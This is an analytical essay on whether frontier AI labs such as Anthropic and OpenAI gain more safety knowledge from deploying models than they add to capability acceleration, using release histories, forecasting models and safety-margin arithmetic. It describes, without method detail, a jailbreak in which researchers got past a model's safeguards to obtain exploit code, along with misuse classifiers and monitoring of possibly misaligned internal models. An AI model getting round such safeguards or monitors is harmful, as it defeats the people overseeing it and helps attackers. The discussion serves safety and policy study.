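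Brundage was closely involved in the discussions about releasing GPT-2, so he is a good source on the reasons, though he is defending his own work. His description better fits what OpenAI did. A company that releases a model in stages is learning from use, whatever it believes about the future of AI. The two sides agree more about policy than about history, because OpenAI's post allows for limiting risky models to trusted users. They differ mainly over whether the people who want to release or the people who want to wait should have to make the case when the evidence is unclear.

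The staged release taught OpenAI less about misuse than it might have. People could run the published model on their own computers, where OpenAI couldn't watch them. GPT-2 also tended to drift into gibberish after a few paragraphs, so it was not much use to spammers. OpenAI was still surprised when people later used GPT-3 to write medical promotions. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance centre at Oxford, told Fortune in 2025 that iterative deployment works best when a company releases often and changes little each time, and that some of OpenAI's new systems might differ a lot from the old ones.

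### A model for about fifty partners

Anthropic restricted a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that in internal tests the model could turn software flaws into working attacks and chain them together. This was one of Anthropic's main reasons for avoiding general release, so the company learned about the most worrying ability before anyone outside used the model.

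Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that selected organisations would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others got access. The company's progress report in May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

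The most useful lesson was that the slow part of software security had shifted from finding flaws to checking and fixing them. Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched only 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Anthropic learned this about the wider world with roughly 50 partners and no public users.

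The bottleneck would have become obvious without Glasswing, because Linux kernel developers were already dealing with a flood of security reports by April. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also finalising a similar model for a small set of companies, so OpenAI was in a position to learn about the bottleneck too.

A private trial also produces evidence that outsiders can't check. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that something about the data seemed wrong, and that Anthropic would not release the details. Anthropic said that it was early in the usual 90-day period before disclosure, that it was probably missing some patches, and that maintainers were overloaded. Publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers, so some secrecy was unavoidable,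 but Anthropic could have let independent auditors see the data.

Anthropic could not learn much about misuse from Glasswing, since its partners were defenders. To learn more, the company planned to introduce new safeguards with an upcoming Claude Opus model, which was less dangerous than Mythos Preview, and refine them there. It could then see how attackers got around the filters while they had less to gain. This works to the extent that people attack filters on a weaker model in the same way, and with as much effort, as they would on a stronger one.

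### What the release of Fable 5 added

On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It said neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for general release. A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, and said its safeguards were now robust enough. Glasswing partners got the same model with fewer restrictions, under the name Mythos 5.

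Before the release, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. In more than 1,000 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in brief testing. A small team of specialists may therefore have learned more in a short time than a larger group did in many hours, though Anthropic didn't give enough detail to compare their methods.

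Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code.

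Two facts weaken the impression that public use exposed in days a failure that 1,000 hours of testing had missed. The bounty's headline result concerned universal jailbreaks, whereas the Amazon method was narrow. Amazon was also already a Glasswing partner, so Anthropic could have asked Amazon's researchers to attack the guarded model before release, and would probably have learned of the same method.

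The release taught Anthropic more about how other people would react. The company had no agreed way to tell officials how serious a jailbreak was. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had seen the Amazon report, told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the government's response seemed well out of proportion to the report. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* was more sympathetic to the government, arguing that if people could easily get round the safeguards, Fable 5 might carry the risks that had kept the unguarded model private. Afterwards Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it.

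Another surprise concerned Fable 5's restrictions on helping to build frontier AI models, which Anthropic hid from users. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Fortune (2026) reports that the company soon apologised and made the restrictions visible. Trials with business partners had not prevented the mistake. But the mistake was about a policy, so Anthropic could have learned how researchers felt by publishing the policy in advance.

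### What Anthropic could learn during its pause

In late 2026 Anthropic again held models back. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company had paused general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and improved its monitoring. Both decisions were separate from the six-week delay in training the next model.

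Anthropic's existing models stayed available during the pause (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*), so the company could continue to study how people used and misused them. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's fairly new method for detecting misuse, in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation straight after replying. On Fable 5, these assessments caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless conversations. Since June the method had revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

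Some people could also use models that the public could not. Anthropic had given embedded evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture access similar to an employee's. For use by the company's own staff, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review before internal deployment, automated monitoring and classifiers that block some actions. The report argues that a misaligned model is more likely to cause catastrophic harm through use inside the company than through customers' use. If so, internal use is the more important place to look for that kind of failure, and a lab could pause general release and still learn most of what it otherwise would about it.

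Anthropic also had more people working on these problems. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.

The company could not learn how the public would use and attack the unreleased models. It evidently did not think it needed this knowledge to improve its filters, because otherwise the pause would have made no sense. It is too early to know whether the filters improved as much as they would have with the new models in public use. Anthropic could test this after the next release by counting how many of the first month's successful attacks its testers had already found.

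### Adaptation and determined misuse

Defenders of general release can reply that small trials don't give society a chance to adapt. OpenAI gives this as one of its reasons for iterative deployment, and the argument doesn't depend on the lab discovering anything. Teachers, employers and lawmakers need practice with a technology even if its maker already understands it, and a trial with 50 software companies doesn't give them that practice.

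The reply is strongest for changes in everyday life. No trial among staff would have led schools to rethink homework. But if one lab holds back while its rivals release similar products, people will adapt to those products instead. Some adaptation begins before release. Anthropic says that Glasswing prompted many organisations to scan their own code with models that were already public, so they were preparing for an ability they could not yet use. The overloaded maintainers already knew about the danger and needed time, which a wider release of Mythos Preview would have taken away.

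Determined misuse is harder to detect in small trials. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2025 spying campaign in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against roughly 30 organisations. Those attackers would not have signed up for a bug bounty. Some attacks are also spread over many requests that look harmless on their own, so a lab has to see a lot of traffic to recognise them. Anthropic now keeps data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly for this reason. Anthropic therefore learned things about attackers from real users that it probably could not have learned from its testers. However, it learned them from models that were already public, and attackers of this kind will try other labs' models too.

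Learning this way can harm people. In the $3/p$ uses that a lab needs to be fairly sure of seeing a failure, the failure occurs three times on average. That may be acceptable if the failures are insulting replies, but not if they are attempts to build a biological weapon. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". That is too harsh for most of the failures labs have found this way, but it would be fair if a lab relied on general release to find the worst ones.

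Anthropic did not rely on public deployment to improve its biology safeguards for Fable 5. It launched the model with a filter that sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that by August, Anthropic had cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests. The company rewrote the filter's rules in more detail, asked experts for feedback and retrained the filter. Anthropic said that waiting for a better filter would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. Its stated reason for not waiting was the benefit to users, not anything it expected to learn from them.

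## Does deployment bring danger closer by more than it brings safety closer?

A lab can learn something from a release that nobody else would have learned for months, but the release can still leave people less safe if it also brings dangerous capabilities closer. Labs publish accounts of the safety lessons, but nobody can directly observe how much a release speeds up dangerous capabilities, so estimates depend on models and informed guesses.

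### How a release speeds up capabilities

A lab can spend the revenue from a deployed model on computing power for larger models and more experiments. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 it covers. In the simple model of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth of AI's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. But that model assumes that better software alone can't produce runaway progress, which its authors call contestable.

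A release also shows investors what their money might earn. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that the next increases in computing power cost so much, with such uncertain returns, that investors will fund them one at a time, seeing how the resulting products sell before funding the next. A lab with excellent research but no products would find it harder to raise money from them.

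Rivals may respond to a successful product by rushing out their own. Deployment also gives labs data from users. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, quotes the writer Tom Reed's argument that, outside coding, most of the data needed for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will come only from deployment across the economy. If Reed is right, the conversations a lab uses to learn about its model's failures may also help it train a more capable one.

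Serving customers takes chips that a lab could otherwise use for research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example of a company that devotes 64% of its computing power to capabilities research and 19% to customers. They roughly estimate that capping the research share at 15% from January 2027 would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. Without a cap, a lab can use its customers' money to buy more chips, so a release probably slows its research only for a while.

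Finally, a lab's staff can use its models to do AI research. This needs only internal deployment, so a lab can speed up capabilities without releasing a model to the public.

### The disagreement over ChatGPT

In early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, debated how much the release had sped up progress towards AGI, meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.

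Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. Christiano found this unreasonable. He argued that people had underestimated language models and would have realised this sooner or later, probably when GPT-4 came out. He suggested asking how much investment ChatGPT's release had moved forward, and by how long.

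Some of the disagreement was about definitions. Habryka was counting all investment in AI, including what large technology companies spent internally, and put the 2023 total at $200–500 billion. An extra $10 billion was therefore an increase of 2–5%. Christiano accepted that, and estimated that such an increase would bring AGI forward by 1–2 weeks, or less than a week if it lasted only a year. Allowing for other effects, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would probably have delayed AGI by 1–4 weeks. Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks.

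| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment | 2–5% | 2–5% |
| Effect of each extra dollar | No special multiplier | 3–5 times that of other AI investment |
| What would have happened anyway | People would soon have realised what the models could do | Less certain that others would have matched ChatGPT |
| Rivals | Some further acceleration | A small chance of a very large effect on the race |
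| Acceleration | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |

Much of the gap between Christiano's and Habryka's estimates comes from Habryka's multiplier. Habryka expected a good part of the new money to go directly towards AGI, whereas much AI investment pays for applications. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by 3–5 gives 3–10 weeks. Habryka also favoured a higher figure because of the possible effect on the race and the chance that new investment would attract more. The higher estimate is weakly supported, since Habryka admitted to huge uncertainty about the multiplier.

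The investment total is also uncertain. Another commenter thought Habryka's figures were too high, because a company spending $50 billion in a year might have to hire about 55,000 people, and guessed that the major companies would spend about $50 billion combined. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for new companies gives $150 billion, of which $10 billion is about 7%. At Christiano's rate, that would bring AGI forward by about three weeks.

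Christiano also thought that the OpenAI team behind ChatGPT would have built something equally good even if alignment researchers had not developed RLHF. Habryka disagreed, and later pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved aggressively towards users. Outsiders had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If they were right, Sydney's behaviour suggests that companies without RLHF would have struggled to match ChatGPT, though its problems may have had other causes.

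Later evidence hasn't settled the question. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear acceleration on several measures, apparently starting with the reasoning models of 2024. That seems to favour Christiano, since ChatGPT came out two years earlier, in 2022. But a shift of a few weeks would be almost impossible to detect in such data, and investment that ChatGPT attracted may have helped pay for the reasoning models.

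### Does a small speed-up grow?

Conjecture argued in 2023 that even a small early speed-up can have large consequences, because progress is roughly exponential for a time. This is true of the level of capability, but not necessarily of the date when AI becomes dangerous. Suppose capability grows as $e^{gt}$ and a release immediately raises it by a fraction $x$. Every later level then arrives earlier by

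$$\frac{\ln(1+x)}{g}$$

If capability doubles every year, a one-time 10% boost brings each later level forward by about seven weeks, whether that level is one year away or ten. The time gained keeps growing only if the release also raises the growth rate $g$, for example by permanently speeding up the growth of investment. Christiano and Habryka's disagreement about rivals is partly about whether this happened.

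Christiano also worried about holding capabilities back. If people underestimate AI for longer, progress may be slower now but more abrupt when they find out what it can do. Researchers call the potential that goes unused in the meantime an overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* considers a policy that restricts the computing power used for training, and concludes that it would lead to rapid progress later only if the restriction ended suddenly and progress could catch up with where it would have been without the restriction.

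Conjecture replied to Christiano that using up an overhang is hard to distinguish from discovering new capabilities. For example, a small group knew about chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason in writing, for a few years before it became widely known. Labs then trained models to reason this way, which made them much more capable. The delay in the idea spreading slowed progress during those years, whatever happened afterwards.

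### When AI does the research

By 2026, AI's contribution to AI research probably mattered more than anything Christiano and Habryka had discussed. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times.

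Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica adds that the estimated pace falls to 1.4 times the old pace when METR includes other labs' models.

These figures allow a rough comparison with ChatGPT. If the pace is 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2. Progress that now takes a year would then take

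$$12 \times \frac{2}{1.2} = 20 \text{ months}$$

A year of using AI at this rate would therefore put Anthropic about 8 months ahead of where it would otherwise be. With a pace of 1.4 and the same 80% share, it would be about three and a half months ahead. Even the lower figure is close to the top of Habryka's range for ChatGPT. But other labs also use AI in their research, so if only Anthropic stopped, the date when somebody builds dangerous AI would move much less.

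Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling the work of each researcher. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that capability depends on both training compute and better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need compute for experiments, which AI assistance doesn't supply. If labour and experiments matter equally, the labour speed-up has to be the square of the methods speed-up. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a methods speed-up of 2 to 3 times, which requires a labour speed-up of 4 to 9 times. Since new ideas also become harder to find, Cotra guesses that Anthropic's researchers now work about 10 times as fast as they would without AI.

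The company's staff informally report an increase of about 12 times. Kwa (2026) argues only that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' effective output, based on the amount of code that Anthropic's contributors merge each day. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's calculation, which assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before.

Little of this acceleration requires a public release. According to Mowshowitz, the public models alone could be consistent with one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise unchanged progress, but adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes the acceleration clearer. A lab that withholds a model from the public but lets its own researchers use it therefore avoids much less acceleration than "unreleased" suggests. Earlier releases still contribute, because their revenue helps pay for the research.

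### How much time a delay buys

The AI Futures Project has modelled several ways of slowing down. Lifland reports median delays to two milestones, when AI can fully automate AI research and when it can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Wait before using each new model for capabilities research | Delay to automating AI research | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
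| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The 14-day figures assume that a lab keeps waiting throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has adopted the wait only as an experiment. The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Lifland stresses that the results are very uncertain.

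Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining, the first main stage of training, has a much smaller effect in the same model. It pushes dangerous capabilities back by 2–3 days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The lab's researchers keep working during the delay, so they make up most of the lost time.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find a similar pattern for superintelligence. A 14-day wait delays it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. During the wait, researchers can keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Gould and Bostock's results don't independently confirm Lifland's, because both use the AI Futures Project's forecasting model.

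These models are sensitive to how quickly AI learns to judge research. ronbodkin modified the AI Futures model so that AI improves more slowly at choosing experiments whose measured gains turn out to have real value. This moved the predicted date for AI outperforming top experts at nearly everything from June 2027 to February 2029, a far larger shift than any of the proposed waits would produce.

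*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes delays on using a new model that apply only inside the lab from delays that also apply to outside users. With an internal delay, a lab could in principle sell a model and learn from its users before letting its own researchers use it to build a successor. But rivals could then use the model in their own research, so an internal delay works better as a rule for every lab than as one lab's choice.

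### The safety margin

The safety margin is the date when dangerous capabilities arrive minus the date when adequate safety methods are ready:

$$M = T_{\text{danger}} - T_{\text{safety}}$$

It is positive if the methods are ready in time. Suppose a deployment brings safety forward by $a_s$ months and danger forward by $a_d$ months. The margin changes by

$$\Delta M = a_s - a_d$$

An early safety finding makes adequate methods available sooner only if it is a bottleneck, meaning that the date they become available depends on when the finding arrives. If a lab learns four months early how to stop spam, but everyone is still waiting for a way to detect deception, that date doesn't move. If a finding comes $A$ months early and has probability $q$ of being a bottleneck, the expected gain is $qA$ months.

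A finding that arrives 4 months early, with a one-in-four chance of being a bottleneck, is therefore worth about one month of safety progress. Setting that against the two estimates for ChatGPT gives very different answers:

| | Acceleration | Change in safety margin | Chance of being a bottleneck needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 1–4 weeks | Up to 3 weeks better | 6–23% |
| Habryka | 8–16 weeks | 4–12 weeks worse | 46–92% |

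The net effect is positive across Christiano's whole range, though only barely if the acceleration was four weeks, and negative across all of Habryka's. The 4 months and the one-in-four chance are illustrative and don't come from ChatGPT's record. Many of the lessons labs have published, such as what spammers want, seem unlikely to determine when people can control dangerous AI. The failures of OpenAI's long-running model are more likely to, but the company found those without a public release.

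The comparison also assumes too large an advance for a lab that hasn't released its model yet. In the earlier example with four labs, such a lab's expected advance was one month, not four. A quarter of one month is about a week, which Christiano's lowest estimate would nearly cancel.

On the other hand, safety researchers usually learn more than one lesson from a release. The time saved on each lesson adds up if they need the lessons in sequence, but if they can work on them in parallel, only the time saved on the last one they finish counts. Most releases probably also cause less acceleration than ChatGPT did, since few have surprised so many people.

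Suppose the six-week pretraining delay also makes one of the four labs start looking for a new model's failures six weeks late, while the other three start on time. At the same rates as before, the expected wait for a given finding rises by about nine days. With a one-in-four chance of a bottleneck, that sets safety progress back by about two days, while the delay postpones danger by 2–3 days. The two effects almost cancel out, so the value of the delay depends mostly on what Anthropic achieves with the extra time. Anthropic says it will use the time mainly to improve its security and its models' alignment.

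### Research that needs elapsed time

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, thinks speeding up AI in exchange for progress on safety research is usually a bad trade. Some research goes faster with more people, but other research has to happen in sequence because each idea depends on understanding the previous one.

In Soares's simplified example, aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can split 900 of them into five-year pieces to work on at the same time. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Bringing it forward by two years is fatal because it leaves only 24 years for the 25-year pieces, even if doing so completes the other 900 person-years at once.

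If $S$ is the longest piece of sequential research, $W$ the research that people can share out, and $N$ the number of researchers, the time to readiness is roughly

$$\max\left(S,\ \frac{W}{N}\right)$$

When $S$ is larger, extra research of the second kind doesn't bring readiness any closer, so $a_s$ is zero and any acceleration is a pure loss. Soares's rule of thumb is that observing how current systems behave is easier to divide among researchers, while developing new theories takes longer and depends more on doing the steps in order. By that rule, most lessons from deployment come from work that can be divided, which is the less scarce kind.

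Soares expects theories to need time partly because scientific fields often start with slightly wrong ideas that a new generation must replace. That has happened in mathematics and physics, but it doesn't show how much alignment depends on such theories, and labs have made progress on monitoring and training without them. The example is also most persuasive when the time available is close to the time required. If dangerous AI is two years away and the necessary theory takes 25, a few weeks make no difference, and only a very long slowdown would help.

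The main reply is that time close to dangerous AI is worth more than time now. A commenter on Soares's post, *A note about differential technological development*, thought the key period runs from when people understand the basic shape of AGI until AI becomes strongly superintelligent. The commenter guessed each doubling of that period could be worth something like 0.5% to 1% of the future. Researchers in that period would have more relevant systems to study, and probably more money and public attention. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* similarly argues against pausing too early, when safety work achieves less. It also warns that nobody can time the critical period precisely, so it favors adjustable limits.

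If a month of late research is worth three months of early research, a release that costs one early month but adds two weeks to the late period is a good trade, because those two weeks are worth a month and a half of early research. This only works if the release lengthens the late period. Christiano's point about overhangs gives some reason to expect that ChatGPT's release did, since people learned earlier what AI could do and so had less to be surprised by later. Using AI to speed up capabilities research shortens the late period. If the pace doubles, safety researchers have six months to study progress that would otherwise have taken a year.

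AI might also speed up the sequential research. Cotra compares Anthropic's researchers to people who experience ten days for each day that passes outside. If safety theorists worked that fast, Soares's 25 years would take two and a half. But METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, and developing a new theory of how minds work is very different from those tasks. Lifland doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, even allowing for the labs' plans to use AI in safety research.

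## Can a lab say the harm would have come anyway but the safety would not?

A lab that builds dangerous technology can argue that its rivals would build the same systems a little later if it stopped. Stopping would then prevent little harm, but the world would lose the lab's safety research. This defence assumes that rivals would replace the lab's harmful work but not its safety research. That may be true of a particular lab, but the lab has to show that it is.

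### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) makes a careful version of the argument. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 focuses on the total risk from all developers' models. It argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, the least careful companies "would set the pace", and careful ones could no longer do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. It also said it could not commit on its own to the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry.

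Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. But Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote to the promise always allowed an exception. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened it to cover any rival that was about to reach a dangerous level without equivalent safeguards. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could relax them if rivals did not match them, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

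The argument about pace is plausible when rivals are only a few months behind. The argument about research depends on how long the pause lasts. A lab that pauses for six months still has its staff and existing models, and very little of the research in the LessWrong study needed a frontier model. Anthropic planned to use its six-week training delay for more work on security and alignment. After a pause of several years, a lab's models would be far behind, and it might have trouble paying its researchers.

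### The same assumption on both sides

Suppose that if a lab stayed out of the race, a rival would build a similar model two months later. The lab can fairly say that most of the harm would have come anyway, but so would many of the safety findings, because the rival would also have a model to study and users running into its failures.

If the rival would make all the same findings, each two months later, then the lab's presence brings danger and safety forward by the same two months. The safety margin doesn't change. The lab improves the margin only if the rival would miss some of its findings. Suppose those would otherwise take 22 months, as in the earlier example of an obscure failure. If the rival would make a share $k$ of the lab's findings, they arrive early by an average of

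$$A = 2k + 22(1-k) \text{ months}$$

Let $p$ be the chance that adequate safety methods are held up for lack of one of these findings, with each finding equally likely to be the one needed. The expected change in the safety margin is then $pA - 2$ months, which is zero when $p = 2/A$.

| Share of findings the rival would also make | Average advance | Chance of a bottleneck needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
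| All | 2 months | 100% |
| Three quarters | 7 months | 29% |
| Half | 12 months | 17% |
| None | 22 months | 9% |

The numbers are only illustrative, but a lab that says the harm would have come anyway and the safety would not is assuming the last row, which means claiming that a competent rival with a similar model would learn nothing the lab had learned.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) leaves room for this mistake. It sets rules for cases where the company thinks industry-wide risk is high but goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk. The company must then explain in a report how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals', what the benefits of going ahead are, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust,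 a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

These requirements are useful, but the policy treats risks and benefits differently. It lets Anthropic judge its risks in light of those that other developers will impose anyway. It lists the company's ability to contribute to safety research as a benefit, but does not require Anthropic to estimate how much of that research others would do anyway. Anthropic could include that estimate in its reports, and adding one sentence to the policy would make it mandatory.

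Conjecture objects even to the claim that the harm would have come anyway. It argues that if every alignment researcher excused a small acceleration because somebody else would soon have caused it, the accelerations would quickly add up. Conjecture also distrusts the argument because advancing capabilities brings money and prestige, so people will look harder for reasons to do it than for reasons not to. And since any one group can go ahead without the others' agreement, groups will do it more often than they should. Conjecture therefore wants the case for speeding up AI to be overwhelming, not just plausible.

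The fact that labs' contributions add up doesn't show that any one lab's contribution is large. But labs' incentives are a good reason not to take a lab's word that it is special.

### How a lab could show that it is different

The best reply to the consistency test is that labs aren't interchangeable. Two labs with equally capable models may learn very different amounts from them, because one studies its models more closely and publishes more of what it finds. If a careful lab held back, the lab that took its place might also release its model with weaker safeguards and do more harm. Amodei makes the right comparison when he describes Anthropic's founding aim as making the overall risk from AI lower than if the company did not exist.

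One way to test this is to compare the number of useful safety findings a lab publishes per frontier model it builds with the number published by the rival most likely to replace it. On this test, Anthropic's large share of the public incidents in METR's catalogue counts in its favour, because a finding that a lab keeps secret doesn't help anyone else. But Anthropic can't count all its researchers' work as extra, because many of them would have done safety research elsewhere if the company had never existed.

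A lab could also point to rivals that have adopted its methods. Williams and Freund report that 11 other companies have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's since 2023, and that such frameworks helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. This is probably the best evidence of Anthropic's influence, although METR may have originated the idea. But Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 changes as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, without adding the new risk reports that Anthropic introduced at the same time. Comparing the 11 companies' policies before and after February 2026 would test whether this is happening.

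Costly restraint is a third kind of evidence, since a careless lab would be less willing to give up money for safety. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei defended Anthropic's record by saying it had held Mythos back for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control. But OpenAI was also planning to offer a similar model to only a few companies, so the lab most likely to have taken Anthropic's place might have been cautious too. Restraint is stronger evidence when a rival faced the same choice and went ahead.

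### The Race to the Top

Amodei calls his theory of how Anthropic influences other companies the "Race to the Top". The idea is to show that responsible practices are possible, then rely on competition for staff, customers and good publicity to make other companies adopt them. He says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

In November 2026 Amodei acknowledged "a real tension" in this strategy. A leading company can do more to pull others upward, he said, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall, though he says the company has made many mistakes.

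In a footnote, Amodei adds that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. This weakens the case for being first. If Anthropic could have much of its influence from slightly behind the frontier, the benefit of leading is only the extra influence, and the company has to weigh that against the extra acceleration. Amodei doesn't estimate either amount. A company a few months behind might earn less, which is a separate reason to lead, but it could still attract researchers, publish its methods and study models close to the best available.

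The acceleration could be substantial, since Anthropic is developing its AI about twice as fast as last year, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI, said that both companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). This is one researcher's impression, but it is the opposite of what people inside the labs should see in a Race to the Top.

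### A broken promise?

Many people had understood Anthropic's old policy as a promise to stop. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute said it meant the company would stop building its tools if it believed their capabilities had outgrown its ability to control them. A critic on LessWrong wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, said that Anthropic was dropping its "veneer of safety" and had always paid too little attention to the harm current chatbots cause.

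Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, replied that a unilateral commitment to pause was never a good idea, and regretted that the original policy so strongly implied one. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because admitting it would trigger very burdensome safeguards or even a pause.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer honesty to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also note that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. But they think dropping the promise makes the company more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks.

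Honesty is a good defence against hypocrisy charges, but it doesn't help Anthropic pass the consistency test. If a company drops a commitment because rivals won't match it, the commitment is no longer evidence that the company is more careful than those rivals.

The dispute grew in November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, with *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety. It says the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports the organisers' claim that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage. They also object to the dropped pause commitment and accuse the company of lobbying to weaken safety bills. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

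The signatories include people who want AI development to stop and people who want it to speed up, so the statement shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread. But they probably disagree about what would have happened without the company, and the statement doesn't cover that question.

The lobbying charge partly concerns Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft left out some of what the company wanted, partly because its ideas about slowing down were so new. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and rejects this reply, arguing that people normally take a draft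 bill as a statement of what a company is asking for. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei has since said a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

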